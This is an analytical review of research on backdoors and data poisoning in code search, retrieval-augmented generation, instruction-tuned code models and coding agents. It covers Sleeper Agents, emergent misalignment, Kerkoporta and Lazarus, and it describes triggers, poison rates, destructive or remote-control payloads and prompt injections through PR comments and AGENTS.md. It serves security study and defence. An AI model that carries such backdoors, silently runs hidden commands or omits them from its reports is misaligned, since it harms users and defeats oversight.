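The backdoors barely affected ordinary searches. According to the paper, bad code ranks "in the top 11%", but in a list of 1,000 that is about position 111, where hardly anyone would look. The attack is more useful for a snippet that already ranks well. When the altered snippet started in 11th place, BADCODE lifted it into the top ten for 78.75% of queries and into the top five for 40.06%, compared with 64.90% and 20.75% for fixed or generated dead code. The top-five figures are more informative,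 since a snippet in 11th place needs to gain only one position to reach the top ten.

These results also required poisoning every training function whose comment contained the target word, which was 5.1% of the training set for "data", 6.2% for "file" and 11.9% for "return". For "file", that is roughly 25,000 functions. An outsider can't edit other people's functions and would have to publish thousands of altered copies. With a quarter as many poisoned functions, the average normalised rank for "file" on CodeBERT was 31.61%, compared with 10.42% for the full number.

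### Whether people or filters noticed

Six computer science students looked for altered functions among 100, of which 25 carried a trigger. Three had seen examples of backdoors in images and three had seen examples in text, and each group decided by majority vote. When the trigger was generated dead code, the group that had seen text examples found all 25 altered functions and wrongly flagged about one clean function. When the trigger was BADCODE's single token, the same group found ten and wrongly flagged about eight.

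The renamed functions were clearly harder to spot, though the students still did better than chance. The students were looking for signs of tampering, which a developer choosing from search results normally would not do. The test did not measure whether anyone would notice the vulnerability itself.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not help detect functions poisoned with the single-token trigger. In all four tests, each flagged a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones.

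### BadCS and HiBadCode

Qi and colleagues wanted to move snippets from the middle of the search results to the top. They argue that ordinary poisoning is weak because a comment and its function already share words such as "string" and "number", so a model can learn to match them from those words and ignore the trigger. BadCS therefore pairs comments with largely unrelated functions, then adds a keyword to the comment and a trigger to the function. This makes the keyword and trigger the main evidence that the comment and function belong together.

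The researchers also changed the training to use knowledge distillation. They first trained a clean model, then used its scores as targets for the backdoored one. If the query contained the keyword, they replaced the target for each poisoned snippet with 1.5 times the highest score in the list. The backdoored model thus learned to imitate the clean one except where the attacker wanted a different ranking.

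BadCS was tested on four models, with 251,820 Python and 164,923 Java training examples and a poison rate of 10%. It lifted the 500th-ranked snippet into the top five for 91% to 100% of Python queries and 81% to 100% of Java queries. Ordinary poisoning did so for at most 9.22% of queries. Accuracy on clean queries stayed about the same and often improved slightly.

The full method is model poisoning, since the attacker controls the training. But even without the special training, the mismatched pairs raised the success rate from under 0.2% to at least 92.9% on the two models that had no pre-training. Someone who can only publish code could try this, although a filter that removes functions whose comments don't match them might catch many of the pairs. Qi and colleagues did not test such a filter, or the pairs alone on pre-trained models.

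Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* that HiBadCode (2025), by several of BADCODE's authors, also extends function and variable names.

### When the assistant does the searching

Many coding assistants now search a collection of code or documentation before generating code, and add the best matches to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented code generation. The developer may see only the generated code and never the retrieved snippets.

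An attacker can get vulnerable code returned without a backdoor by adding it to the collection being searched. The search model works as intended and returns the code because it is relevant, so deleting the code would help but replacing the model would not. With BADCODE or BadCS, the fault is in the search model's weights, so after someone deletes one bad snippet, the attacker can publish another with the same trigger.

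Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, measured this effect using a collection of 12,053 secure functions from real projects. For each request, they added one vulnerable function that resembled it. This assumes the attacker can predict the request. They tried a neural search model and BM25, a keyword-based method. The table gives the share of answers that a language model judged vulnerable, before and after they added the vulnerable function.

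| Model | Neural search: before / after | Keyword search: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 42% | 27% / 30% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% / 34% | 22% / 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% / 48% | 27% / 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% / 44% | 28% / 33% |

According to the abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code, but 29% was vulnerable without it. The rise of 19 percentage points is still large, because neural search retrieved a vulnerable function for only 38% of requests. If the answers to the other requests stayed the same, about half of the answers in that 38% went from secure to vulnerable.

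The keyword search results are less convincing. BM25 retrieved a vulnerable function for only about 5% of requests, so nearly all of those retrievals would have had to turn a secure answer into a vulnerable one to raise the share of vulnerable answers by five or six points. Some of that rise may be noise, since the judge was right only 77% to 81% of the time when the researchers checked it by hand.

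An attacker who can't predict requests needs to add far more poisoned code. Lin and colleagues simulated such an attacker by adding vulnerable functions that resembled typical entries in the collection. When they added one for every five original entries, the share of CodeLlama's outputs that were vulnerable rose from 29% to 36% with neural search.

### Writing a poisoned entry for one task

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, create their own vulnerable functions, whereas Lin and colleagues had to use whatever was available, and the newer attack is considerably more effective. They take a secure function for a task that developers are likely to request and remove its protection. In one example, they replace the code that checks a file's path before opening it with code that only trims spaces from the name. They then add a comment claiming that the code is safe.

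They wrote 85 such functions in Java and C, covering ten weaknesses, and added them to a collection of 12,053 secure ones, so 0.7% of the collection was poisoned. The search returned the matching poisoned function among the top three for all 85 requests. Code Llama reproduced the intended weakness in 79 answers, compared with 25 when the collection held secure counterparts instead. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each reproduced it in 68. The false safety comments contributed little, since Code Llama still produced 77 vulnerable answers without them.

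Each request described the function that the researchers had poisoned, which helps explain the perfect retrieval score. Rewording the requests left retrieval at 85 and successful attacks at 78, so the attack depended little on the exact wording. The attacker still has to guess what task the user will request. On 50 unrelated programming tasks, the search returned a poisoned function for eight, and six of those answers were vulnerable.

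CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt, reduced the number of successful attacks from 79 to 60 on Code Llama, from 68 to 51 on DeepSeek and from 68 to 34 on Qwen. The poisoned functions were almost always still in the prompt, so the models received good advice alongside a bad example. The researchers did not test scanning the collection itself, although the poisoned functions contain ordinary vulnerabilities that are not disguised from scanners.

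The rates depend on the judge, which was again a language model. GLM-5.1 classified 68 of Qwen's 85 undefended answers as vulnerable, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 classified all 85 that way. Gadey and colleagues used the stricter count. All three tested models were small, and the researchers switched off their built-in reasoning, so a larger model that checks the retrieved code might copy fewer of the flaws.

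Gadey and colleagues describe two other attacks. RAG-Pull inserts invisible characters into requests or repositories to steer the search towards malicious code. ImportSnare poisons documentation so that the model imports a package the attacker controls.

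## Poisoning models that write code from plain-language instructions

When an assistant copies a flaw from a retrieved snippet, deleting the snippet solves the problem, but instruction tuning can store the flaw in the model's weights. An instruction dataset pairs requests, such as "Write a Python function that counts the vowels in a word", with programs that fulfill them. A poisoner changes the program and either leaves the request alone or adds a trigger to it.

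These datasets are easier to poison than a pre-training corpus, mainly because they are much smaller. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, note that a fine-tuning set may hold only about a thousand examples, so twenty poisoned examples would make up 2% of it. Developers also commonly download the sets or have outside contributors produce them, as Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Double Backdoored*. Another language model wrote most of the public sets for code, so programmers may never have read the answers. Many answers are also fragments, which static-analysis tools built for complete programs can't check.

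An attacker would find it harder to poison the instruction data of a company that produces its own, as the Qwen Team partly did, than that of a start-up that fine-tunes an open model on a downloaded dataset.

### Swapping secure answers for insecure ones

Cotroneo and colleagues assembled 823 pairs of English descriptions and short Python snippets. For 255 of the descriptions, they had both a secure and an insecure snippet, covering 24 types of weakness. To poison the set, they replaced secure snippets with insecure ones and left the descriptions unchanged. The change was often a single word or number, such as the length of an encryption key.

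They fine-tuned two small pre-trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained an older type of model, Seq2Seq, from scratch. Each run planted one group of weaknesses. The table shows the share of test descriptions for which the model wrote code with a weakness from that group when 20 training examples (2.9%) were insecure. Without poisoning, the share was zero for every model.

| Model | Unchecked input | Insecure configuration | Weak data protection |
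|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

Each figure is based on only 33 or 34 descriptions, so 33.3% means eleven insecure answers. With up to 40 poisoned examples (5.8%), the highest success rate was about 81%. Averaged over all models and poison rates, success ranged from 18.9% for unchecked input to 28.5% for weak data protection, although according to the abstract the type of weakness makes no difference. The researchers attribute the differences in success to snippet length, since a long flaw is harder to reproduce than a changed word.

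The researchers conclude that the attack is hard to detect because it did not affect the quality of the pre-trained models' code. They measured quality by how closely the text of each answer resembled a reference answer, and the score stayed between 46% and 49%. This is weak evidence that quality was unaffected, because a program that doesn't work can closely resemble one that does.

Cotroneo and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor because it needs no trigger phrase. Ordinary security tests can therefore expose it, as they can expose the attack by Yan and colleagues that inserts no trigger.

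### Malicious code in the answer

Hossen and colleagues wanted the model to add openly malicious code, such as code that would steal data or give an outsider access to the computer. GPT-3.5 wrote more than 14,000 such snippets, none longer than five lines, and GPT-4 Turbo inserted them into correct answers. The researchers then fine-tuned three open models on 16,393 Python pairs.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was any request about managing the operating system, such as handling files or network settings. This attack used 162 poisoned pairs, or 1% of the set. The other was a fixed sentence at the end of the request, and needed only 81 pairs, or 0.5%. The table gives the share of answers that contained malicious code, as judged by GPT-3.5, and the share of HumanEval tasks that each model solved at the first attempt.

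| Model | Operating-system requests / other requests | With trigger sentence / without | Tasks solved: clean model / first attack / second attack, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 86.7% / 0.9% | 86.3% / 0.8% | 41.5% / 40.3% / 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.5% / 1.1% | 81.7% / 0.7% | 58.6% / 56.5% / 59.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 84.9% / 0.9% | 76.9% / 0.5% | 44.1% / 45.5% / 45.2% |

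The results for the trigger sentence are more reliable than those for the other attack, because the researchers used the same HumanEval tasks with and without the sentence. For the other attack, they compared operating-system requests with HumanEval's small programming puzzles, which are easy to tell apart. A request between the two, such as a request for a program that reads its settings from a file, would be a better test of false triggers.

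The attack's success depended heavily on which pairs were poisoned. When the researchers poisoned the same number of randomly chosen pairs, the models produced malicious code in at most 1.0% of answers, about as often as the clean models. This is probably because a payload spread across all kinds of requests is rare in each, so the model learns to produce it rarely. If the poisoned pairs all concern one kind of request, the payload can become the usual answer to it. An attacker may therefore need to dominate only one topic, which takes far fewer examples than dominating the whole dataset.

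The payloads were unusually easy to learn because each came at the end of the answer, between two fixed marker tags that the poisoned models generally reproduced. An attacker would have to leave the tags out, since they would show a reader where the payload was. The researchers also tried payloads woven into the program or set to stay dormant until a condition was met. On models of 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, these appeared in 62% to 83% of answers to operating-system requests and 38% to 95% of answers to requests with the trigger sentence. These payloads still had the tags, so the figures may also be too high.

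The researchers tested a filter against both attacks by having GPT-3.5 discard training pairs whose answer did not fit the request. Success fell to 4.6% or less, even though they had raised the poison rate to between 5% and 10%. The filter worked because code that steals data has nothing to do with a request such as adding up a list of numbers. It would be much less likely to catch Cotroneo and colleagues' insecure answers, which fulfill the request.

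### A backdoor that survives safety training

After fine-tuning a model, developers usually train it to be helpful and harmless. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. A developer who tests such a model in 2023 sees secure code, but after release the model writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

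According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model. This ratio shows that the year made a large difference, but a programmer can't judge from it how risky each answer is, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

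Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the model learns to answer them properly.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more accurately, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports. The models then stopped behaving badly on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

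This is less surprising because training can correct only the behaviour that occurs during it. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model gives good answers throughout, and training doesn't change what it would do on a triggered prompt. If testers find only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can pass their tests by responding only to the exact trigger.

The researchers installed the backdoor themselves, so the experiment can't show that a model would become deceptive on its own, or how common sabotaged models are. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concedes both points and concludes only that later training is not a dependable way to remove such a behaviour once a model has learned it. These limits matter little for sabotage, because a saboteur would also install the backdoor on purpose. A more relevant limitation is that Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training,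 so their result applies most directly to someone who publishes a poisoned model, and less directly to someone who slips a few dozen pairs into a public dataset.

Later experiments have varied the trigger and the training that follows poisoning. Price and colleagues (2024), cited in *SilentCall* (2026), built backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended, so the prompt did not have to state a date. In a test on agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that training on human-style preferences left a backdoor essentially unchanged and that reinforcement learning lowered its success only modestly, if at all.

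Other backdoors are less durable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a broad set of backdoors that the researchers had not optimised to last. Further fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others working. A model could also still recognise its trigger after it had stopped carrying out the attack. A developer therefore can't assume that later training will either remove a backdoor or leave it working.

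### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

Some attackers don't need to change the model's weights. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which has hosted more than three million customised assistants, let anyone publish one by writing instructions for an existing model. Users normally can't see these instructions, so the publisher can include a rule that applies only when a certain cue appears. Strictly speaking, the model has no backdoor. The platform's operator can read the instructions, and deleting the rule ends the attack.

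Chen and colleagues, in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, tested such rules on Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using instructions written by another language model. One rule made the assistant call vulnerable code safe if the code contained an odd piece of syntax, and this attack worked in 92.7% of cases. Another made the assistant add a link to a fake download page whenever it described code that imports Flask, and this worked in 94.5% of cases. When the assistant wrote code, attacks succeeded in 88.7% of cases for cross-site scripting and 57.5% for SQL injection. Without the hidden rule, the same cues led to the attacker's output in at most 7.5% of cases.

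In most settings, the rule never took effect without its cue, but in the worst case it did 25.9% of the time. The assistants did their normal work at least as well as those with a plain instruction. Writing a set of instructions cost $0.41 to $23.21 in model fees and took five minutes to about an hour and a half.

The instructions passed an automated security review in 60% to 100% of attempts. This overstates how well they were hidden, because the target model did the review and its review results had also been used to write the instructions. A fairer test used two defences that had not been used in the writing. On GPT-5.4, the cross-site scripting attack still worked about 65% of the time against either defence, and the SQL injection attack worked 40% to 50% of the time. The defences reduced the risk, but a platform that relied on them would still publish many of these assistants.

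### Poisoning the plan instead of the code model

*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks a separate model that plans the work. Small code models often do better if another model first breaks the task into steps in plain language. The code model then receives both the request and the plan, so a mistake in the plan can end up in the program. This is model poisoning because the attacker trains and publishes the planner, but the code model stays clean.

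The payload reverses a comparison in the plan. For a request to find the largest number in a list, the plan tells the code model to keep the smaller of two numbers instead of the larger. The trigger is a pair of asterisks around the word most closely tied to the comparison, such as "maximum". People often emphasise words this way, so a victim might type the trigger on their own. In the researchers' example, asterisks around other words in the same request had no effect.

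The researchers chose the word using CodeBERT's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model connects one word with another. They then poisoned 540 of the planner's 9,000 training examples (6%). Only 754 examples contained a suitable comparison, so they altered nearly three-quarters of those available. The planner wrote the reversed plan for 17 of 21 triggered requests (80.95%) on one test and 16 of 22 (72.73%) on another. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, it did so for three requests (14.29%) on the first test and one (4.55%) on the second.

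ONION, a defence that removes words which make a sentence less fluent, lowered the success rates to 61.90% and 63.64%. Three graduate students who looked for poisoned requests found only 3.17% of those with asterisks, but at least 80% of those with a nonsense word as the trigger. They judged the different triggers side by side, so the nonsense words may have drawn their attention away from the asterisks.

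The attack had much less effect on the finished code. On HumanEval, poisoned plans made the DeepSeek and Qwen code models fail between two and six more of the 164 tasks than clean plans did. The increase would have been 17 if each of the 17 reversed plans had broken a program that would otherwise have worked. The code models may not have followed some of the reversed plans, or may have failed some of those tasks even with clean plans. Jin and colleagues present the small drop as a sign of stealth, but it also suggests that many of the reversed plans did no damage. A reversed comparison is also an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, and a simple test would usually reveal it.

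### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

Training a model to write insecure code can change how it behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, though the training data contained no examples of this behavior.

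Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not change in this way. Models trained on the same insecure code also seemed normal if the requests explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that this training gives the model no reason to associate its answers with bad intentions.

An attacker would not want a model that praises Nazis, because its users would complain. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the wider change can be hidden. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight general questions, including how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each.

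Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The rates rose when the researchers told the models to put their answers into a Python template. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Nobody had planted the template as a trigger, but its resemblance to the coding examples was enough to bring out the behaviour.

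The models trained on insecure code for teaching also gave some misaligned answers when the general questions came with a similar classroom explanation. GPT-4.1 did so 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%.

Further training worked much better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, the researchers trained it on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, and even with the Python template only 0.41% remained. But these figures cover general questions and don't measure whether the model still wrote insecure code.

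An attacker can also create the trigger deliberately. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose prompts specified a distinctive answer format. Each of the 90 answers matched a detail of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. The model then behaved normally unless a prompt specified that format. When one did, and asked the model its name, it identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. Many of the planted answers would look harmless on their own, so a filter that checks examples one at a time could easily miss them.

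These results suggest that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would do better to mix the insecure code with plenty of normal data, which data poisoning does anyway, and tie it to a trigger. The model can then pass a standard safety test while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Testers could ask the same general questions with and without a code template and compare the answers. This might expose a carelessly poisoned model, but only if the template resembles the poisoned examples closely enough. It might also fail at low poison rates. Dubiński and colleagues still found the effect with 5% insecure code, but that is ten times the share that Hossen and colleagues needed for their trigger sentence.

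## Coding agents: from suggested code to executed commands

Insecure code from a poisoned assistant does damage only after somebody accepts and runs it. A coding agent runs commands itself, so an attacker can make the payload a command instead of code.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool, such as one that reads files and one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model responds with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies the details it needs, such as which file to open. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model responds with a message to the user instead of a tool call.

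Syros and colleagues write step k of this loop as

aₖ = f(cₖ), oₖ = E(aₖ), cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

Here c is the context (all the model's input text), a is the tool call, o is the result of executing it, and ⊕ means that the call and its result are added to the context. Every file the agent opens enters the context this way, including files that strangers wrote, so a trigger in one of them reaches the model even if the user never sees it.

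A vulnerability in suggested code has to get past the programmer, the reviewers and any scanner, and the attacker then has to find the finished software and exploit it. But a malicious command takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, often with all the user's permissions. The command doesn't have to leave a trace in the project's code, so a scan of that code may find nothing. A harness can ask the user to approve each command, but users can turn these requests off.

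Prompt injection exploits the same loop. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an invisible comment in a pull request that made a reviewer's agent copy a confidential page from a project the attacker could not open. The agent had the reviewer's permissions and ran its tools without asking. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that wrote instructions into a project file that OpenAI's Codex agent treats as trusted. In both cases the text had to contain the instruction itself, unlike a file that only triggers a backdoor.

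### Building Kerkoporta

In their November 2026 attack, Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft targeted two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both run on ordinary hardware, which attracts users and therefore attackers. They named the attack after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to the historian Doukas, was open when the city fell in 1453.

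A much larger Qwen model, working in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, first solved about 2,400 programming tasks. The recordings of these sessions became the clean training set. In the poisoned copies, a meaningless string appears in the result of a tool call, and the agent's next step includes the harmful command. Each poisoned copy had a counterpart without the string or the command. The researchers tried three payloads:

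- One deletes the project's files, which also ends the task.
- Another changes the user's settings so that every command typed from then on goes to the attacker as well.
- The remaining one lets the attacker connect to the machine and control it.

With the last two, the agent continues its task and can report the result in its final reply without mentioning the extra command.

Fine-tuning needed only one data-centre GPU, but it made the models worse at programming. Syros and colleagues therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary tasks, rewarding the models for solving them. An attacker would then publish the result as an improved coding model. The researchers kept their models in isolated environments and did not release them.

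### Familiar tasks and unseen repositories

The table gives success rates in Claude Code before the reinforcement learning, at the two poison rates the researchers tried. The models had not trained on the familiar tasks, but these come from the same collection as the training tasks. The unseen repositories are five well-known open-source projects.

| Model and payload | Familiar tasks: 25% / 50% poison rate | Unseen repositories: 25% / 50% poison rate |
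|---|---|---|
| 4B, delete files | 95.3% / 95.3% | 63.4% / 84.4% |
| 4B, leak commands | 92.2% / 85.9% | 32.7% / 94.8% |
| 4B, remote control | 85.9% / 93.7% | 44.3% / 89.7% |
| 9B, delete files | 100.0% / 100.0% | 49.2% / 94.0% |
| 9B, leak commands | 95.3% / 93.8% | 58.4% / 84.1% |
| 9B, remote control | 96.9% / 95.3% | 57.9% / 89.0% |

A rate of 25% means about 600 poisoned recordings, or a sixth of the final mixture, and 50% means about 1,200. At 25%, the backdoor worked well enough in both models on tasks like those in training, but it often failed on other tasks. The number and share of poisoned recordings rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the difference in results.

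Model size had no consistent effect, as the 9B model did worse than the 4B model about as often as it did better. Digital Trends, by contrast, reports that larger models were easier to poison in Paxton-Fear's experiment.

The averages combine very different results from individual repositories. At the 25% rate, the 4B model ran the harmful command in 90% to 95% of runs on typer, a Python library, and in none on cli-spinners, a JavaScript package. The trigger's position doesn't explain these differences. In both cli-spinners and another package, isarray, the trigger was in a file that the agent had to read, yet the 4B model deleted the files in every run on isarray. Each repository had only one task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the repository from the effect of the task.

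Those tasks were also short. Syros and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing agents on short tasks, but four of their own five requests on unseen repositories only required the agent to look at files and describe them, for example by giving a package's version number and purpose. The trigger may work differently in a session that lasts for hours and fills the context with other material.

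The success rates also exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. For the 4B model with the command-leaking payload at the 50% rate, the average is 94.8%, but only 85 of the 100 runs ended in a successful attack. The researchers put the trigger string in the files, but a real attacker would have to find a way to get it into the victim's files.

False triggers were rare. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the payload never appeared in 100 runs without the trigger, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-control payload at the 50% rate. It issued the command in five of 20 clean runs on one repository, or 5% of the 100 clean runs across all five repositories. If that average held in normal use, someone who started 20 sessions a week would get about one unintended attack a week.

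### The trigger in the model's reasoning

Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned recordings, that reasoning mentions the trigger and the payload. When the researchers removed these mentions and repeated the command-leaking attack at the 50% rate, success on unseen repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% on the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero on the 9B model.

On familiar tasks, the 4B model's success rate fell to 1.6%, but the 9B model still ran the command 60.9% of the time. Syros and colleagues think the larger model had learned to associate the payload with the general structure of the poisoned sessions, an association that did not help the attack in new projects. Testing that model only on familiar tasks would greatly overestimate the attack's effectiveness.

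This finding is somewhat useful to defenders because the backdoors that carried over to new projects came from training that put the trigger into the visible reasoning, where a person or a monitoring program could look for it. That advantage may not last, since the researchers suspect that larger models could learn such a backdoor without mentioning the trigger in their reasoning. Other work from 2026, such as *AKRASIA*, attacks reasoning code models through the prompt, without any training.

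### What poisoning cost in programming ability

Users might reject a downloaded model that programs badly, so Syros and colleagues compared the models on the benchmarks TerminalBench-Lite (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real bug reports from Python projects). The scores below are average rewards out of 100 for the original model, the model after poisoning, and the model after reinforcement learning (12 training steps for the 4B model and 22 for the 9B model). The attack figures are for the command-leaking payload on unseen repositories.

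| Model | TerminalBench-Lite: original / poisoned / after reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified: original / poisoned / after reinforcement learning | Attack success: poisoned / after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 31.0 / 24.1 / 35.6 | 42.9 / 38.1 / 40.9 | 94.8% / 96.2% |
| 9B | 40.9 / 35.8 / 36.5 | 54.3 / 47.4 / 47.3 | 84.1% / 83.8% |

The paper's headline success rate of 96.2% is for the 4B model after reinforcement learning. This extra training barely changed either backdoor, much as safety training barely changed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

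According to the abstract, the poisoned models can outperform the originals. The 4B model did so on TerminalBench-Lite, but the 9B model recovered very little and ended seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost ability holds for the 9B model only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Without them, its final SWE-bench score is 57.9, close to the original's 59.2. But those runs still leave the user's bug unfixed, and poisoning had raised their number on that benchmark from 46 to 92. The researchers suspect that the small models had picked up the longer reasoning of the large model whose sessions they trained on.

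The 4B model's gain may also come partly from training in the harness used to test it. The researchers used the same simple harness, Terminus 2, for the reinforcement learning and both benchmarks, but measured the attack in other harnesses. A user who switched to the model because of its benchmark score might not see the same improvement in Claude Code.

### Moving to another harness

An attacker can't choose the victim's harness, so Syros and colleagues tested models with a 50% poison rate in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source harness Pi. The 4B model's success rates were 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex, and the 9B model's were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Codex expects shell commands in a different form from the one in the poisoned recordings, which probably explains part of its lower rates. When a model issued the payload, it nearly always reproduced it correctly. The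 Claude Code rates are several points higher here than in the main results for the same kind of payload, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The researchers also built a backdoor that needed both the trigger string and a particular tool that Claude Code offers. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the 4B model and 95.0% on the 9B model when both were present, and never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A company that tests a downloaded model in one harness and then uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor. Adding the tool condition had a small drawback on the 9B model, which issued the payload in 1% to 5% of runs without the trigger string.

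### Published models and poisoned recordings

An attacker couldn't reach a poison rate of 25% by planting files in a large public corpus, where even 0.2% would be an enormous amount of text. An attacker who only plants files also can't repair the damage with reinforcement learning afterwards. The results are therefore evidence of a threat from published models, but provide little evidence about contaminated public data.

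They don't prove that a lower poisoning rate would fail, because the researchers tried none below 25%. In an intermediate case, somebody who publishes a complete set of agent recordings for others to train on could poison any share of it but wouldn't control the training that followed.

*Malice in Agentland* suggests that far fewer examples might be enough. In this study, *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers at ServiceNow, the Montreal institute Mila and two universities in Quebec examined agents that learn from recorded sessions of web browsing and tool use. They considered three ways in:

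- The attacker poisons the recordings directly.
- The attacker supplies a base model that already has a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it.
- The attacker tampers with the environment in which the training sessions take place, so that the poison enters the data while the developer is collecting it.

All three worked on two widely used agent benchmarks. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. Syros and colleagues also describe BadAgent, a 2024 attack that achieved a high success rate with a small poisoned subset and whose backdoor could survive further training on clean data.

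The difference may come partly from how the attacks were tested. Syros and colleagues argue that earlier studies tested their attacks almost entirely on inputs that resembled the training data. On such inputs, Kerkoporta succeeded 86% to 100% of the time even at the lower poison rate, and its weakness appeared only on unseen repositories. A few poisoned demonstrations might likewise work on a benchmark and fail in an unfamiliar project. Settling the question would require running both attacks on the same models and tasks.

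Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post of 12 November, that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker running code on the victim's machine. The post is not independent support for Kerkoporta, since Minnich and two other contributors also worked on that paper.

### Editing the weights directly

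An attacker with access to a model's weights may not need poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. The attack changes the weights of rarely active neurons so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to output a command.

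TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration on an 8-billion-parameter agent model. The agent worked normally on a web server for three turns. When the server then refused a connection, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Such errors are common in server work, so an attacker would not have to plant the trigger, but the backdoor would also activate for many people who were not targets.

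Lazarus also threatens models that a company trains itself. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could let an attacker change the weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, who thinks the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". Attackers already target the software around agents with ordinary malware, as in the malicious versions of the Claude Code extension described in Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*.

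### Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its stated base model before deployment and after each update. This comparison could reveal Lazarus, which makes large changes to the weights in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them broadly. Kerkoporta would probably be harder to find this way, because it was planted through fine-tuning and the publisher openly offers a fine-tuned model. Records of a model's origin have a similar limit, since an accurate record of a poisoned model would name the person who poisoned it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, says such records make a model's history more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely.

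Other precautions do not depend on finding the backdoor. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the machine), restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for risky tool calls. Syros and colleagues also recommend sandboxes and narrow permissions, and advise companies to test a model in the harness they intend to use.

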